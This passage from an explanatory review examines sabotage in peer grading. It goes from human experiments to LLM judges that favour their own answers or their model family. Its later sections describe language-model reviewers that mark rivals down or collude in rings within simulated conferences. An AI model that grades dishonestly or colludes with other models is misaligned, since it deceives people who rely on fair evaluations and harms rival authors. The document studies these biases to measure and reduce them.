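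Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, also changed the reward and kept the task the same. One of the experimenters describes the set-up in *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* (The Conversation). The 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted each one to an exhibition of their choice. In every round, each participant also scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10, without knowing who had made them. Pictures with high scores went on display. In one condition, each displayed picture earned a fixed sum. In the other, the successful artists shared the reward, so each rejected picture left more for the rest.

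When the artists shared the reward, some reviewers gave lower scores to pictures competing with their own for the same exhibition. The experimenters concluded that these reviewers did this deliberately to gain an advantage. Reviewers also agreed with each other less. This is weaker evidence of sabotage, because competition also made the pictures more varied and innovative, and honest reviewers may well disagree more about unusual pictures.

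To check the reviewers' decisions, the experimenters recruited 620 people online who had not taken part in the game to rate the pictures, and collected 23,627 ratings. Judged by these ratings, competition led reviewers to reject more good pictures. They also rejected more pictures overall, but the ones on display were no better on average. The outside raters may have had different tastes from the reviewers, but they rated pictures from both conditions, so a constant difference in taste could not explain why reviewers did worse under competition.

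The largest study uses data from Threadless, a company that holds weekly T-shirt design contests and lets its community rate the entries from 0 to 5 stars. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2024) analysed 38 million ratings that about 75,000 designers gave to more than 150,000 designs over ten years. Threadless usually picked three to six winners a week from the designs with the highest average ratings. Winners received money and store credit, and Threadless printed their names on the shirts.

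Many designers kept rating in weeks when they had no design in the contest, so Riedl and colleagues could compare the ratings a designer gave as a competitor with those the same designer gave as an outsider. This removes the effect of people who are always harsh. They also compared competitors' and outsiders' ratings of the same design, which removes the effect of design quality. Since the outsiders were designers too, expertise alone cannot explain a difference between the two groups.

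The researchers' sign of sabotage was a rise in the probability that a designer would give a rival zero stars. This misses milder dishonesty, such as giving three stars to a design that deserves five. But they also checked the average number of stars, and neither measure showed sabotage overall. Competitors gave 0.024 more stars on average than outsiders did and were 0.8 percentage points less likely to give zero.

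The average hides a pattern. Riedl and colleagues measured each designer's skill by the average rating of that person's earlier designs. Their estimates imply that entering the contest changes a designer's probability of giving a particular rival zero stars by

−0.071 + 0.012 × (rater's skill) + 0.019 × (rival's skill)

Most designers had a skill between 1 and 3.5. Competing raises the probability that a rater gives a rival a zero by almost 4 percentage points when both are at 3.5, and lowers it by 4 points when both are at 1. A weak rater at 1 becomes slightly more likely to give a zero to a strong rival at 3.5, and a strong rater becomes slightly less likely to give one to a weak rival. Two designers of average skill hardly change their behaviour.

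The one remaining honest explanation for competitors' low ratings is that designers might enter in weeks when they expect the other entries to be poor. This would be difficult, because Threadless did not show them the other entries before they submitted. In 2005, Threadless also doubled the prize to $1,000 without notice. Over the next six months, competitors' probability of giving a zero rose by 2.2 percentage points relative to outsiders', even though outsiders rated the new designs higher than the old ones. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the test with an invented date four weeks earlier.

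The larger prize clearly made competitors less generous, but it did not make them hostile on average. They were 3.7 points less likely than outsiders to give a zero before the change, and still 1.5 points less likely afterwards. Riedl and colleagues suggest that designers treat kindness to weak rivals as a moral credit that makes it easier to be unfair to strong ones. The ratings fit this idea, but they would look the same if designers liked encouraging beginners and wanted to win.

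Small changes in behaviour can still alter the outcome if they affect the leading designs. Riedl and colleagues estimate that sabotage changed the winner in 12% of contests and at least one of the top three places in 48%. In close contests, it changed the winner a quarter of the time. Designers could also rate their own work, and 97% of those who did gave it five stars. This changed the winner in only 1.4% of contests, because so many designers did it that the effects largely cancelled out.

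### Do strong or weak contestants sabotage more?

Who sabotages seems to differ between the Threadless data and the envelope experiment. On Threadless, stronger designers were more likely to give competitive zeros, and past winners gave them much more often than others. In the envelope experiment, students mainly undercounted rivals who had produced more than they had, so slower students had more rivals to undercount.

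Earlier research is divided too on how skill relates to strategic behaviour. Riedl and colleagues list the envelope experiment and one other study as evidence that low skill goes with strategic behaviour, Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment as evidence that high skill does, and a further study as having found no link. Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment is doubtful evidence about skill, because they gave all their workers the same costs, so the workers' outputs differed only because of their choices and luck.

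The studies may disagree partly because they define a strong contestant differently. Riedl and colleagues looked at a designer's record in earlier contests, while Carpenter and colleagues looked at who was ahead after half an hour. The chance of winning also differed. In a room of eight people with similar outputs, a student who was a few envelopes behind still had a chance of winning the $25. An average Threadless contest had about 400 entries, and a weak designer would have lost no matter how many zeros they gave others. If this explains the difference, people in both settings sabotaged when lowering a rival's mark could plausibly have made them winners. Neither study tested this directly.

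There is less dispute about which rivals people sabotage. On Threadless and in the envelope experiment, people marked down rivals who were doing well, as the theory of contests with three or more players predicts.

The most skilled designers on Threadless were more likely to compete again after heavier sabotage, although the theory suggests that strong contestants might stop competing because they attract so much of it. Riedl and colleagues estimated how much sabotage each design had received and looked at whether its designer entered again the next week. When sabotage was one standard deviation higher, designers in the top fifth by skill were 12% more likely to enter, while those in the bottom fifth were 16% less likely. Laboratory studies, including an online experiment by Balietti and Riedl (2021), have found that victims are more likely to drop out.

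Riedl and colleagues suggest that strong designers find fierce competition exciting and may take sabotage as proof that others see them as serious rivals. But Threadless showed designers their average score and never the individual ratings, so they would have had to guess that sabotage was behind a disappointing average. A strong designer might also come back because a low score seemed like bad luck.

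### What may carry over to language models

Sabotage does not require human psychology. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention satin bowerbirds, whose males often destroy the decorated structures that rivals build to attract females. Males that do this may leave more offspring, so the behavior could evolve without any bird understanding the contest. Reinforcement learning with a rank-based reward could produce sabotage in a similar way.

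In the grading experiments, people gave far fewer bottom marks than would have served their interests. Fear of being found out cannot explain much of this restraint, because the marks were anonymous. The students counting envelopes identified themselves only by number, the art reviewers and artists did not know each other's names, and Threadless kept individual ratings secret. So a model with no reputation to protect is not, for that reason alone, a more dangerous grader than these people were.

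Reputation and retaliation matter when people can see who did what and will meet again. *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy* reports on a game in which members of six research laboratories solved problems and reviewed each other's solutions. In the open version, where authors knew their reviewers, each solution a player accepted raised by about 2% the chance that others would accept that player's next one. Accepting other people's work brought no such benefit in the closed version. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, good behaviour disappeared in the last round, which also suggests that people had been thinking about future rounds.

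A language model that starts each judging task with no record of the previous ones cannot return a favour or punish a rival for an earlier low mark. This removes one reason to be fair and one reason to be unfair. Both could return if an evaluator gives the model a history of who marked whom.

Guilt is harder to compare between people and models. Riedl and colleagues assume that people feel guilty when they lie about a rival's work. Consistent with this, people in the laboratory sabotage less when the instructions use the word "sabotage". A language model might hold back whether or not it feels anything like guilt, because models learn from human writing, which mostly condemns cheating, and developers train many of them to be honest. This restraint might depend on how the prompt describes the act, so an experiment on models should try both neutral and loaded wording, as Harbring and Irlenbusch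 did with people.

The emotions of competing may explain why students marked harshly when doing so could not help them. There is no strong reason to expect the same emotions in a model, but one that has learned from human accounts of rivalry could imitate the behaviour when a prompt mentions a contest. The envelope experiment shows how to separate this imitation from strategy. Researchers need one condition without a contest, one with a contest that ignores the judge's marks, and one in which the marks help decide the winner. Without the second condition, they would mistake any effect of the word "contest" for strategic downgrading.

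The fall in output is less likely to carry over to models. Students who expected unfair marks may have decided that careful work was not worth the effort, but a model normally has no information about how its answers will be graded, and it loses nothing by writing a good one.

Finally, people differ from each other more than copies of a model do. In the tournament with peer marks, a few students wrote down zeros, many reported one or two envelopes too few, and others counted correctly, so each student's average included some honest marks. On a leaderboard, a single model may grade thousands of answers under the same instructions. If it tends to mark strong rivals down, that bias can recur across questions, and averaging over more questions will not remove it.

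## Do LLM judges favour their own answers, and does that amount to marking rivals down?

Most language-model judges rank their own answers higher than other judges do. They do this even when they have nothing to gain, so incentives aren't needed to explain it. Some of this preference is correct, because strong models often do write the better answer, and some comes from ordinary judging errors, but the rest is bias. Most studies measure the gap between the scores a judge gives its own answer and a rival's, which can grow when the judge raises its own score and leaves the rival's unchanged.

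### Four ways to reach the same two scores

Suppose a judge gives its own answer an 8 and a rival's answer a 6. Let Q be the score that a perfectly accurate grader would give. The judge may add something to its own answer, which is inflation (I), or take something off the rival's, which is deflation (D):

own score = Q(own) + I

rival's score = Q(rival) − D

The gap between the two scores is therefore

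score gap = [Q(own) − Q(rival)] + I + D

A gap of 2 points can arise in any of these ways:

| What the judge does | Own answer deserves | Rival's answer deserves | I | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades both correctly | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Flatters itself | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Marks the rival too low | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Does a little of each | 7.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In every case, the judge gives its own answer an 8 and its rival's a 6. The 2-point gap can come entirely from the judge inflating its own score, in which case the rival's 6 is the mark it deserves. Self-exclusion would discard the judge's 8, so the inflation would do no harm, but any deflation of the rival's score would still count in full.

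A low mark for the rival does not establish favouritism either. A severe judge that takes a point off every answer, including its own, has a D of 1 and an I of −1, which cancel out in the gap. In a pairwise comparison or a ranking, nobody can separate I from D, because an answer can only move up if another moves down.

Even when D is positive, the judge may not be downgrading. It may sincerely underrate a good answer and give it the score it believes is right.

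### Early explanations: recognition and familiarity

Much of the later research responds to two papers from 2024. In one, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had language models summarise news articles and then judge the summaries. The models could often tell their own summaries from those written by people or other models. When the researchers trained models to do this better, the models' preference for their own summaries also grew. On one of the two sets of articles, swapping the authorship labels on the summaries reversed the preference.

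Koki Wataoka, Tsubasa Takahashi and Ryokan Ri proposed that a judge may favour its own answers because it finds them unsurprising, even if it doesn't recognise them as its own. They looked at perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text. A perplexity of 10 means that at each step the model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely words. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity because it consists largely of words the model considers likely. According to the summary in Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, GPT-4 clearly preferred its own answers, and judges in general rated low-perplexity answers more highly than human graders did.

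Which explanation is right matters for sabotage, because a judge that can identify its own answer could favour it on purpose. If the bias comes from familiarity instead, the judge will favour any answer written in a familiar way, including a close rival's.

Neither line of work showed how much of the preference was mistaken. Summaries and conversations have no answer key, so a judge that often chose its own output might have been right.

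### When one answer is right and the other is wrong

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by using tasks that a computer can check: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and was not shown which model had written each answer.

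Better models chose their own answers more often. They were also better judges, and when exactly one answer was correct, they were usually right to vote for themselves. On the mathematics problems, about 97% of such votes by Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model, were correct, compared with 95% for the large Llama model. On the other two tasks, both models' figures were between 81% and 89%.

When its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Across all comparisons, including those where both answers were right or both were wrong, it chose its own only 55% and 52% of the time. In programming, the link between a model's ability and this kind of error was weaker, though the large models still favoured their own faulty code in roughly half to three-quarters of such cases.

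These results are consistent because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with a rival's on 100 problems, and exactly one of the two answers is correct each time. The judge's answer is correct on 90 problems, and it chooses that answer on 88 of them. Its answer is wrong on the other ten, and it still chooses that answer on eight. It has then chosen its own answer 96 times and been correct in 92% of those choices, even though it chose its own answer 80% of the time when that answer was wrong.

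In all eight of those cases the rival loses a comparison it should have won. This harms the rival, but rivalry isn't needed to explain it. A judge that makes an error while solving a problem is likely to make the same error while grading it, and will then reject the correct answer whoever wrote it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng make a similar point with a multiple-choice question. To mark someone else's choice, a grader has to answer the question too, and two copies of one model agree more often than two different models do. A person who answered the question and later marked it would also tend to agree with their own answer.

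Chen, Wei and colleagues also found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning before giving a verdict. This too fits the idea that the judges were repeating their mistakes, since longer reasoning gives a model more chances to notice a mistake. A judge trying to win could instead have used the extra reasoning to look for faults in the rival's answer.

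### When the judge does not know

A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it is guessing on a hard question. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) pointed out that earlier experiments had counted such guesses as self-preference. The judge in the example above got 90 problems right and voted for itself 96 times. The excess of six arose because it voted for itself on eight problems it got wrong and did not vote for itself on two it got right. Roytburg and colleagues treated the votes for wrong answers as the harmful part, and asked how many of them the judge would also have given to another model.

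They repeated the comparisons with one change. The better answer stayed in place, but they replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model. The measure of favouritism is then

P(judge votes for its own inferior answer) − P(judge votes for another model's inferior answer)

If a judge is guessing, both probabilities are about the same and the difference is close to zero.

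Roytburg and colleagues applied this check to four earlier lines of research, using nine sets of questions and 16 models. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed no preference for its own inferior answers or preferred those of other models. The paper's introduction attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertainty, but its abstract attaches the same figure to a different statement, so the results for individual models are easier to interpret. Those for the Qwen2.5 family on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, show how much can depend on the judge:

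| Size of the judge (parameters) | Probability of voting for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge chose almost at random. The largest voted for its own inferior answers less than half as often as the smallest did, but it was about twice as likely to vote for an inferior answer when that answer was its own as when it was another model's. So the judges that most often voted for their own inferior answers showed no detectable favouritism, while the most accurate judge in the family showed the most.

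Even this excess may not be due to authorship. Both inferior answers are worse than the same third answer, but they can be worse in different ways. On a mathematics problem, for example, the judge's own wrong answer contains an error it is prone to make, while another model's may contain one it can easily spot. The check therefore removes the effect of guessing, but not of every mistake that the judge makes when answering and repeats when judging.

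Comparing the same better answer with the judge's own answer and with a third model's helps show whether the judge marks rivals down. If the better answer loses equally often in both comparisons, the judge cannot be marking it down to protect its own. This was the usual result for the smaller Qwen judges, but for the larger ones, some losses depended on whose answer the better answer was compared with.

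### When there is no answer key

Leaderboards often rank models on tasks such as giving advice, where researchers need some other measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a "gold judgment" to stand in for an answer's true quality. The researchers subtract it from the score that the judge gives its own answer, and call the result the DBG score. According to Roytburg and colleagues, the gold judgment was a majority vote among three models unrelated to the judges being tested. If a judge prefers its own answers 70% of the time and the panel prefers them 55%, the difference is 15 percentage points.

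Comparing a judge's verdicts with those of the gold judges accounts for the quality of the judge's own answers. It does not show whether the judge overrates itself or underrates its rivals, since every extra win for one is a loss for the other. The gold judges can also be wrong, and if they all favour a certain style, a judge that does not will look biased. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that self-preference depends on both the style of the answers and the data developers use in the later stages of a judge's training.

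Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human graders as the standard. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers. Three trained people rated each one on qualities such as completeness, helpfulness and factual correctness, and the nine models rated them all too. The researchers then fitted an equation to the ratings. Leaving out small adjustments for the quality being rated, it is

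judge's score = δ + β × (human score) + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if it is from another model in the judge's family)

Here δ measures how generous or severe the judge is with everyone, β measures how closely its scores follow the human ones, and γ measures self-preference. If people give two answers 0.5 each, a judge with δ = 0, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25 will give its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40.

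GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias. Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers, mainly because it gave them low scores for faithfulness. It judged that they added unrelated material, whereas human raters saw little difference between the models. The biases were small, but so were the differences between the models' scores. Average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.00, and a gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is comparable to the bias.

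The main results held in several checks, including controlling for answer length and replacing human scores with other models' scores. Human ratings are still an imperfect standard. If a judge likes a certain style more than people do, and writes in that style, the difference in taste will appear as self-preference in the equation.

The equation also cannot distinguish between a judge that raises its own scores and one that lowers its rivals'. The judge that gives 0.65 and 0.40 may be adding 0.25 to its own answers, or it may be scoring those fairly and taking 0.25 off everyone else's. The ratings would be identical, and in the second case the deduction would appear in the equation as general severity combined with a bonus for the judge itself. Telling the two apart would require scores that the same judge gave when it was not competing, which the Threadless study had for its designers.

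Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant. They collected answers to 100 questions from 20 models and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score each answer from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point. They then measured how often each judge chose its own answer in such pairs, and subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons without its own answers to remove the effects of position and general taste. They excluded any judge that failed to pick the better answer at least 80% of the time when the difference in quality was large, because a judge that chooses at random would otherwise appear unbiased.

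More capable models were at least as biased as less capable ones, and more biased by some measures. Yang and colleagues call judges that recognise quality well but still favour themselves "Machiavellian". The name suggests scheming, but the experiment didn't test for it. The judges had no reward to compete for, and a model that judged well but strongly preferred its own style would get the same label. When the researchers had judges compare answers one criterion at a time instead of choosing an overall winner, self-preference fell by an average of 31.5%.

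It is also doubtful that the paired answers were equal in quality. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average and were within a quarter of a point of each other only 48% of the time. Averaging the two scores reduces this noise but does not eliminate it. As a check, human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and they agreed with the automatic method on about 80% of pairs. That figure is respectable because Yang and colleagues chose difficult cases for the check, but some of the pairs must have contained a better answer that the judge was right to choose.

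### Eight judges and 620 medical questions

Ansari and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, with models that were current in 2026. They had eight models answer 620 questions that practising American doctors had submitted to a medical AI service. The same eight models then judged the answers. For each question, a judge saw all eight answers in random order and without names, scored each from 0 to 5 on five criteria, and ranked them.

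The main measure compares how different judges rank the same answer:

self-preference = average place from the seven other judges − place from the answer's own author

An excellent answer gets a good place from everyone, so its quality cancels out. On average, a judge put its own answer 1.22 places nearer the top than the others did. All eight judges favoured themselves, by very different amounts:

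| Model | Average place from all eight judges | Places by which it raised its own answers | Its own score for them minus the others' score (0 to 5) | Share of rivals' answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
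| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The last column shows why counting a judge's votes for itself is misleading. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked itself first, but the other judges also ranked it the best of the eight. The two Qwen models seldom ranked themselves above a rival, but they too ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did.

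GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers three-quarters of a point lower than the other judges did, but still ranked them above those of almost all its rivals. The most likely explanation is that Terra scores all answers harshly and its rivals' answers even more harshly, although the judges' rankings did not have to follow their scores. If so, Terra favours itself only by giving its rivals lower scores than the other judges do. A check that looked only at whether judges score themselves generously would miss this preference.

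Ansari and colleagues had no finished assessment by doctors, so a judge that disagreed with the panel about its own answer could sometimes have been right. But the eight judges could not all have been right every time, because they ranked their own answers in about place 3.4 on average, and accurate rankings would have given an average of 4.5.

Self-preference is also large enough to change the order of the models. The average places in the table include each model's ranking of itself. Without those self-rankings, GPT-5.6 Sol's average worsens from 4.30 to about 4.67 and Claude Sonnet 5's only from 4.39 to about 4.47, so Sonnet overtakes Sol. A single judge could also misplace the seven other models, with no other judges to offset its errors. The two OpenAI judges had the strongest self-preference, and Ansari and colleagues note that OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical benchmarks.

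The researchers changed the set-up to look for a cause. Asking only for a ranking, without the five criteria, made almost no difference (1.26 places). The medical specialty had little effect, and correcting for the order of the answers had none. Longer answers generally did better, but length does not explain the bias, because models favoured their own unusually long answers less than their shorter ones in this experiment and more in a second. In the second experiment, which used 200 simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient, self-preference was about half as strong, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

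The most useful test for the question of sabotage had the judges rank the same answers again, on 200 of the questions, with each model's name attached. A judge that wanted to help itself would then have known which answer to raise and which to lower. Self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. So the judges did not need to know who had written an answer to favour their own, and knowing did not strengthen the preference. This fits poorly with the experiment by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng in which labels reversed the preference, though those labels were false and the experiment used much older models and a different task. Neither experiment gave the judges a reason to want a high rank.

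### Favouring relatives

If judges respond to familiar writing, they should also favour other models that write like them. Such models are common because developers often train new models on text produced by existing ones. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this bias its name. It occurs when a judge scores a "student" model too highly because the judge, or a closely related model, produced the student's training data. The related model may be an earlier or later version of the judge, or another member of the same model family.

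The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The smaller models had not previously been trained to follow instructions, which reduced the risk that they had already picked up another model's habits. After training, they competed in pairs, and the three large models judged them.

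The preference leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as the judge. Each student's score is the win rate its own teacher awards minus the average of the rates the two teachers award, as a percentage of that average. The final score is the mean for the two students. If two equally good students each win 60% of the time before their own teacher and 40% before the other's, the average is 50%, the excess is 10 points, and the score is 20%.

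With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the score averaged 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students over two sets of questions. If the students were equally good, a score of 27.9% would mean that a student won 64% of the time before one judge and 36% before the other. With Llama and Gemini as teachers, the scores were 16.4% and 21.9%. With GPT-4o and Llama, they were close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%. This may simply be because GPT-4o and Llama had similar preferences, since the formula compares the two teachers with each other and also gives zero if both prefer the same student.

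Smaller students benefited more from leakage than larger ones. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn recurring features of their training data, such as formatting. The bias grew with the share of training data that came from the judge and was stronger on subjective questions. The judges were poor at recognising their students' work, so they are unlikely to have favoured it knowingly.

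Favouritism within a family of commercial models is less consistent. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found it in all GPT and Claude judges, but not in Llama or Mistral judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gave higher scores to two older Claude models than the human ratings justified. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), a small study of fiction, found that judges favoured stories from their own family only slightly.

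Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it does not isolate how a judge treats its sibling. The result still suggests that judges favour siblings too. If they had favoured only their own answers, including the sibling's answer in the average should have roughly halved the effect, but the family figure was no smaller than the figure for judges' own answers alone.

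This form of bias affects a ranking even under self-exclusion, because the marks come from another model. Suppose six models grade each other, and two from the same company each give the other half a point too much. Each gains a tenth of a point on its average of five marks. The other four fall relative to those two, although no model gave them a low mark.

Family favouritism counts against the idea that judges are pursuing their own rank. Claude Sonnet 5 does not improve its own place by raising Claude Opus 5's score, and if Opus were just behind, Opus could overtake it. The favouritism does benefit the company that sells both models, and a company that knew about it would have a reason to want its own model as the judge.

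### When a low mark is sabotage

Deflation can now be divided into the part that the judge believes and the part that it does not. Write H for honest underrating, which may come from a mistake or from taste, and G for the amount the judge takes off because a lower mark would help it:

rival's score = Q(rival) − H − G

With nothing at stake, G is zero and the judge gives a score of Q − H. If only the reward changes, Q and H stay the same, so any fall in the score is G plus any general harshness that competing may bring out, which the envelope experiment measured separately. The evaluator does not need an answer key or human graders, because the answer's true quality and the judge's taste do not affect the difference between the two scores.

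None of the self-preference experiments described here changed the reward in this way. They show that judges can damage a rival's position when they have nothing to gain from it, but they didn't test what the same judges would do if offered a reward.

Looking at which rivals lose places is a poor way to detect sabotage. Contest theory predicts that a saboteur will target strong rivals and those just ahead of it. But a judge that sincerely ranks its own answer two places too high also moves ahead of the two answers just above it, which are the rivals a saboteur would choose. Sabotage and self-flattery would therefore look alike in a ranking. Pointwise scoring, in which each answer gets a separate score, makes the two easier to tell apart, because a judge that overrates its own answer doesn't change its rivals' scores.

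The size of a judge's error doesn't show whether it is sabotaging a rival either. Suppose a rival's answer deserves an 8. One judge gives it a 6 whether or not there is a prize. Another gives it an 8 when there is no prize and a 7 when a low score would help it win. The first judge is less accurate in both cases, but only the second commits sabotage, because it lowers the score when it stands to gain.

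## Do language models mark rivals down when the rules reward it?

Some models mark rivals down, at least when the prompt explains how they would gain from it and presents it as an option. In the most direct experiment so far, language-model reviewers took that option in about 10–20% of cases when they acted alone. The rate was 30–80% when they acted in a ring, a group of contestants who agree to favour one another when judging. It is much less clear whether a model would mark a rival down in an ordinary judging task, where nobody suggests it.

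### A conference in which every reviewer competes

In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li and colleagues simulate conferences where agents review papers only from their own research area, so they always score their competitors. The agents follow a formula in 6,660 of these conferences, and a language model makes their decisions in another 90.

The basic version has 500 agents in five areas and runs for 20 rounds. In each round, an agent has a research budget and a few ideas. It can drop an idea, write an honest paper with more or less effort, or fabricate a result. Four reviewers estimate the quality of each paper, with some random error, and score it on ICLR's scale of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. The conference accepts the 27% of papers in each area with the highest average scores. Li and colleagues adjusted the model to resemble a real conference when everyone is honest. For example, a second committee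 would change 27% of the decisions. At NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, the figure was 23% in 2021, when independent committees judged the same papers.

A reviewer who sabotages a rival scores the rival's paper two levels below the honest score, such as 5 instead of 8. With four reviewers, that example lowers the paper's average by 0.75 points. A reviewer who colludes gives an ally's paper a 10 whatever its quality. Each dishonest review has a 1% chance of being audited, and an agent caught by an audit cannot submit papers for two rounds. Li and colleagues ran the conferences in four versions: honest, with sabotage allowed, with collusion allowed, and with both allowed. The agents, their ideas and the reviewers' random errors were the same in each version, so differences in the results come from what the agents were allowed to do.

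### What pays for a calculating reviewer

The agents that follow a formula choose whatever brings them the most acceptances, now and in later rounds, after subtracting the expected loss from a ban. When every agent could submit three papers per round, they sabotaged 10% of the time. When each agent's limit rose with its past scores, from one paper to five, they sabotaged 61% of the time. Under the second rule, a low mark harms a rival's current paper and can also reduce that rival's later submission limit.

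A rough calculation with the model's averages shows why sabotage seldom benefits a reviewer under the fixed limit. An area of 100 agents submits about 108 papers per round, and the conference accepts 29 of them. If a reviewer with one rejected paper pushes a rival below the cutoff, and each of the 79 rejected papers is equally likely to take the free place, the reviewer gains an average of 1/79 of an acceptance, or 0.013. Most of the benefit goes to other agents, as in the contests with many workers. A two-round ban loses the reviewer about 0.58 acceptances, so a 1% risk of a ban from the audit is an expected loss of 0.006. Sabotage therefore benefits the reviewer only if it has nearly an even chance of changing the decision, and many papers are too far from the cutoff for that.

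Li and colleagues measured the damage by adding up the true value of all accepted papers. Sabotage reduced this total by 1.5% under the fixed limit and by 13.5% when limits depended on past scores.

Sabotage and collusion did different kinds of harm. For every 1% of reviews that were dishonest, collusion changed 4.4% of the list of accepted papers and sabotage only 0.7%, because a saboteur cannot choose who takes the freed place. But sabotage made the scores much less informative, lowering the correlation between a paper's average score and its true value by 0.20, compared with 0.002 for collusion. In these runs the agents made some random errors, which increase sabotage. The loss of value under the fixed limit was about 7% with such errors and 1.5% without them, so 0.20 probably overstates the fall in correlation for agents that sabotage only when it benefits them.

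### What a ring adds

A member of a ring has more to gain from the same false mark, because the free place may go to an ally. Suppose Q rejected papers could take the place, each with the same probability, and the reviewer wrote q of them. One successful act of sabotage then brings the reviewer an expected gain of

q/Q

If the reviewer belongs to a ring of k agents, each with q papers among those rejected, and counts an ally's acceptance as its own, the gain is

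kq/Q

In the rough calculation, a ring of five raises the gain from 0.013 to 0.063 acceptances without changing the risk of an audit, so sabotage is worthwhile even if it has only a one-in-ten chance of changing the decision. In a ring of k members, the gain grows by less than a factor of k if the allies have fewer rejected papers than the reviewer or if the reviewer values their success less than its own, and a reviewer that cares only about its own papers gains nothing extra.

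A ring can also help its members directly, but only if they get to review each other's papers. Suppose an author has m allies among the A − 1 other reviewers in the pool, and the conference draws R reviewers at random for each paper. The expected number of allies among them, which Li and colleagues call exposure, is

E = Rm/(A − 1)

They proved that the probability of getting at least one ally lies between 1 − e^(−E) and E, where E is the expected number of allies. The upper limit holds because the chance that something happens at least once is never greater than the expected number of times it happens. The lower limit holds because, if the reviewers are drawn one at a time, each draw misses the allies with a probability of at most 1 − m/(A − 1), so all R draws miss them with a probability of at most e^(−E).

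If a conference randomly assigns four reviewers to each paper, a member of a collusion ring of five has about a 15% chance of getting at least one ally as a reviewer in a pool of 100, and a 0.16% chance in a pool of 10,000. Random assignment therefore protects a conference better as its reviewer pool grows.

Large conferences, however, let reviewers bid for the papers they would like to review. If the organisers grant each ally's bid with probability π before they fill the remaining places at random, the chance of getting at least one ally is at least

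1 − (1 − π)^m

This limit doesn't depend on the size of the pool. In a pool of 10,000, the following share of a ring's papers got in because of an ally's top score:

| Size of ring | Random assignment | 10% of allies' bids granted | 30% of allies' bids granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055% | 11.2% | 29.2% |
| 20 | 0.243% | 42.7% | 71.0% |

For a ring of 20, the organisers would have to grant fewer than 0.55% of allies' bids to keep the chance of an ally reviewing a paper below 10%.

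In *CABAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested collusive bidding with language-model reviewers at a simulated conference with 140 reviewers and 100 invented papers. They put some reviewers in rings of two or three and told them which papers to bid for and favour. Collusive bidding more than doubled the rate at which these reviewers got their target papers, and they scored those papers about two points higher out of 10 than honest reviewers did. The effects on the conference as a whole were modest. Because the models were told to collude, the experiment measures what collusion can achieve, but not whether models would choose it.

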